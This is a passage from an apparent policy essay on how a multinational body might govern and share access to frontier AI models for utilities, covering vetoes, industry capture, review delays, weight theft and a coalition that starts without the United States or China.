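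The members could reduce this risk by making the exchange in stages. A state might first confirm the identities of a hundred applicants and receive a hundred accounts in return. It would admit inspectors only after those accounts had worked for a year. If the body failed to provide the promised access for, say, 60 days, the state could suspend some of its own duties.

That last right would put pressure on the body, but it could also weaken the controls. A producer state that wanted to wreck the agreement could cut off supply and wait for other members to suspend their inspections. Members should therefore be able to suspend duties such as paying fees and reporting on data centres, but not the duty to act against attackers. Contracts with developers in both producer states and stored copies of models would make suspension less likely.

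### What a state would lose by staying out

Open-weight models reduce what the body can withhold from states that refuse to join. Such a state could run Kimi K3.1 Pro and wait some months for the next open model. It would go without the newest abilities and the body's support teams, whose help would matter most to states that lack skilled staff.

A state would also get many of the benefits without joining. If a member's utility found a flaw in a common controller and the maker repaired it, every waterworks with that controller could install the repair. The body could not sensibly withhold repairs from non-members, because the same equipment may control pipelines or power lines that cross into member states. Attackers can also study a published repair to learn about the flaw, so a delay would expose anyone still waiting for it.

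The body could instead give members a head start by warning their utilities while the maker was still preparing the repair. Even a state with a good open-weight model would gain something from this. The head start would have to be short, and each additional recipient could leak the warning.

A dependent state would therefore face a modest penalty for staying out, and the United States, whose own companies make the best models, would face almost none. The exchange could persuade countries that lack access or staff to accept light obligations, but it is much less likely to bring in the two states whose consent the body needs most.

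### Why people abroad should have a say

The other argument for multinational oversight is that people whose safety depends on a decision deserve some say in it. A body of several states could give a say to people abroad, who get none from a company or a single government. This gain in fairness would have to outweigh any loss of accuracy or speed in judging applications.

Some political leaders and developers accept part of this. Burnham has argued that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions on AI (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and called for international cooperation (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

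Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes two useful tests from political theory. The first is that a decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can understand and assess the reasons for it. The second is that people are free from domination only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, so they need a practical way to challenge decisions that affect them. The American order of June 2026 failed both tests for foreign customers, because they did not see the evidence and hardly any of them could contest the decision.

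Customers do not normally vote on how a foreign company sells its products, but they can usually buy something similar elsewhere. The case for giving them a say becomes stronger as dependence grows and alternatives disappear. The case also applies to Americans, who might suffer an attack if the body admitted the wrong person.

People can have a say without a vote, and Rost's tests do not require one. Anthropic or the American government could meet much of the demand for a say by explaining their decisions and letting an independent panel hear appeals. But either could abolish its panel when it became inconvenient, which is the main reason to base the panel on an agreement among states.

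A government's vote also does not guarantee its people a voice, which is another reason to let applicants appeal in their own name. Rost also includes subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level able to do a job well should do it. Under it, national or regional offices would handle ordinary applications, and the international panel would take appeals and difficult cases.

Having many member states would not by itself make a multinational body legitimate. Rost compared six arrangements, from American sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of AI developers, with nuclear inspection as an analogy. Legitimacy and freedom from domination came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system or to keep working under stress. Rost was the only person who rated the cases and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, but it is a reason to have the body hear appeals and publish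 explanations of its decisions from the start.

### Vetoes and bargaining

A large body that required unanimity would approve very few applications. If each member independently objected to 2 per cent of applications, about a third would fail in a body of 20 members and 87 per cent in a body of 100. Real objections would cluster on applicants from certain countries, so fewer applications would fail overall, but utilities in those countries might never get access.

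Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the UN's divided membership would prevent a single global AI agency from working well. In October 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which was not binding. Five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China, Israel and Turkey. Nabil proposes that existing UN bodies handle separate AI problems in their own fields, mainly through voluntary frameworks.

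The vote only partly supports Nabil. The resolution passed, so a majority could act without consensus. But several of the states that did not vote for it have large armed forces, and a rule on weapons does little without them. An access body would likewise achieve little without producer states. Its task would be much narrower, though, than that of the general agency Nabil opposes, and states can agree more easily on a software flaw than on a long-term risk from AI.

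Members should therefore vote on the rules and leave individual applications to officials, much as the IAEA's board does with its fuel bank. A producer state could still physically stop the service. It might accept a limited right to object on published grounds, and other members could at least see how often it used that right.

Officials could not keep politics out of these decisions entirely. One government might support another's doubtful applicant in return for help in a trade dispute. The body could make such deals harder by assigning applications to randomly chosen panels and removing the applicant's name where possible. But a panel needs to know some facts about the applicant's country, such as whether inspectors may visit, so it could often guess the country. The published figures on refusals in each country would help outsiders notice favouritism, although differences between countries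 might also reflect the quality of the applications.

A company or a single government can play favourites too. Before October, Anthropic chose partners without published criteria, and the American government worried about one partner's links with China. A multinational body would expose more of the bargaining to people with different interests, but it would also bring in more people who wanted something from each decision.

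### Capture by industry

The body would need staff who understand frontier models, and many of these staff would have worked for developers or hope to. Developers would also supply much of the evidence. If developers helped write the common tests that Altman and Amodei requested, they would know how to pass them. A new company might not be able to afford the same tests.

Companies would have to persuade several governments instead of one, which should make regulatory capture harder. This protection is weak if every government relies on the same few experts. Equipment makers could also apply pressure, since some might not want anyone to search their controllers for flaws.

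The body's funding could bias its decisions. If it charged developers for each approved user, it would have a financial incentive to approve too many, and if two producer states controlled its budget, they would have a second veto. Fixed contributions from all members, supplemented by a flat levy on developers, would avoid both problems. The body could also require former officials to wait a year or two before joining a developer, though this would deter some of the people it most needed to hire.

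### Delay

Given Anthropic's estimate of how many users need the most advanced tools, the body might receive 200,000 applications a year. If each reviewer could decide four applications a day and worked 220 days a year, the body would need about 227 reviewers. A staff of 36, the size of the European Commission's AI evaluation unit, would decide fewer than a sixth of the applications, and the backlog would grow by more than 168,000 a year.

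Much of the delay would come from staffing rather than diplomacy. The body could approve known operators in groups, through a water association or a regional support team, and reserve individual reviews for riskier uses. It could also grant limited access automatically if it missed its deadline. An attacker might flood the body with applications to trigger this rule, so automatic approval should cover only modest uses, such as explaining a known flaw.

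Diplomacy would delay the rules. Burnham announced the British plan in September 2026, and G20 leaders will meet in Manchester fourteen months later, on 27 and 28 November 2027. That is at least twice as long as the estimated time by which open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking. Even then, the summit may produce only principles. This delay is another reason to let experts revise thresholds between meetings.

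Emergency orders that lapse after a week unless someone justifies them would keep the speed of the existing arrangement. They would also keep its main weakness, because a utility could still lose access to its model for that week without warning.

### Theft and the power of a single body

Storing encrypted copies of the weights abroad would create more copies to steal, while approving more hosted users would not. If each storage site had a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, five sites would have a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one theft. Because a thief needs to succeed only once, the body should keep as few copies as it needs to withstand a cut-off.

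A body strong enough to stop the United States from cutting off a utility might also be strong enough to cut off a country on its own authority. Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats from AI, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that an international monopoly on the technology might erode national sovereignty, although it would need less invasive monitoring.

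The body could regulate access without a monopoly on models, by approving users while developers continue to compete. If officials failed to renew approvals because of a strike or a political dispute, existing accounts should stay open for a fixed period.

States could also create two bodies and let applicants approach both. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each body wrongly refused 20 per cent of legitimate applicants and wrongly admitted 10 per cent of harmful ones, and that their mistakes were independent. Adding the second body would cut the share of legitimate applicants with no access from 20 to 4 per cent, but raise the share of harmful applicants with access from 10 to 19 per cent. If one applicant in a thousand were harmful, two bodies would be better than one as long as an attacker did less than about 1,800 times as much harm as a legitimate user did good.

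A single body with an independent appeals panel is a compromise. The panel would correct some wrongful refusals, and it would examine each file more closely than a second body starting from the beginning. It would not protect anyone if the same states controlled appointments to both the body and the panel, so panel members should serve fixed terms that no government could cut short.

### Starting without the United States or China

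The countries behind the September call for control of frontier AI could start a smaller body without waiting for either producer state. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance developing at three levels: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China agreement on incidents, and UN processes, where these efforts may eventually meet. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both the United States and China on board.

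For loss of control, Krasodomski is probably right, because a coalition cannot make American or Chinese laboratories build their systems differently. Access is partly different. A coalition could provide four things that do not need a producer state's permission:

- a shared service that ran good open-weight models on members' own computers;
- support teams for utilities that could not use such models alone;
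- a common register of genuine water, power and hospital operators;
- an early-warning network for software flaws.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open-weight models for one state's government and critical systems would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that a coalition could afford the service. The coalition would regulate its members' access by setting conditions, keeping logs and hearing appeals.

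The body would be much better at providing access than at preventing misuse, because an attacker it refused could download the same weights. Its conditions would still protect information about the flaws that utilities found.

The register could give the coalition some influence over closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI have to check thousands of foreign applicants, and they might accept the coalition's confirmation that a utility is genuine. This would require a contract rather than a treaty. A developer could end the contract, and the American government could override it, but both would have a reason to keep it if it saved them work and caught impostors.

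The coalition could also try to use its members' markets or their position in the chip supply chain to demand a binding promise of access, despite the risks to its own industries and alliances. It would do better to first build a record of how many applicants it admitted, how quickly it decided and how many abused their access. After two years, that record would give a future American or Chinese government evidence of how sharing control might work.

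The utility would get earlier warnings about its controllers and a support team with a good open-weight model. It could still lose access to a closed American model overnight, but its team could keep working with the open-weight one.
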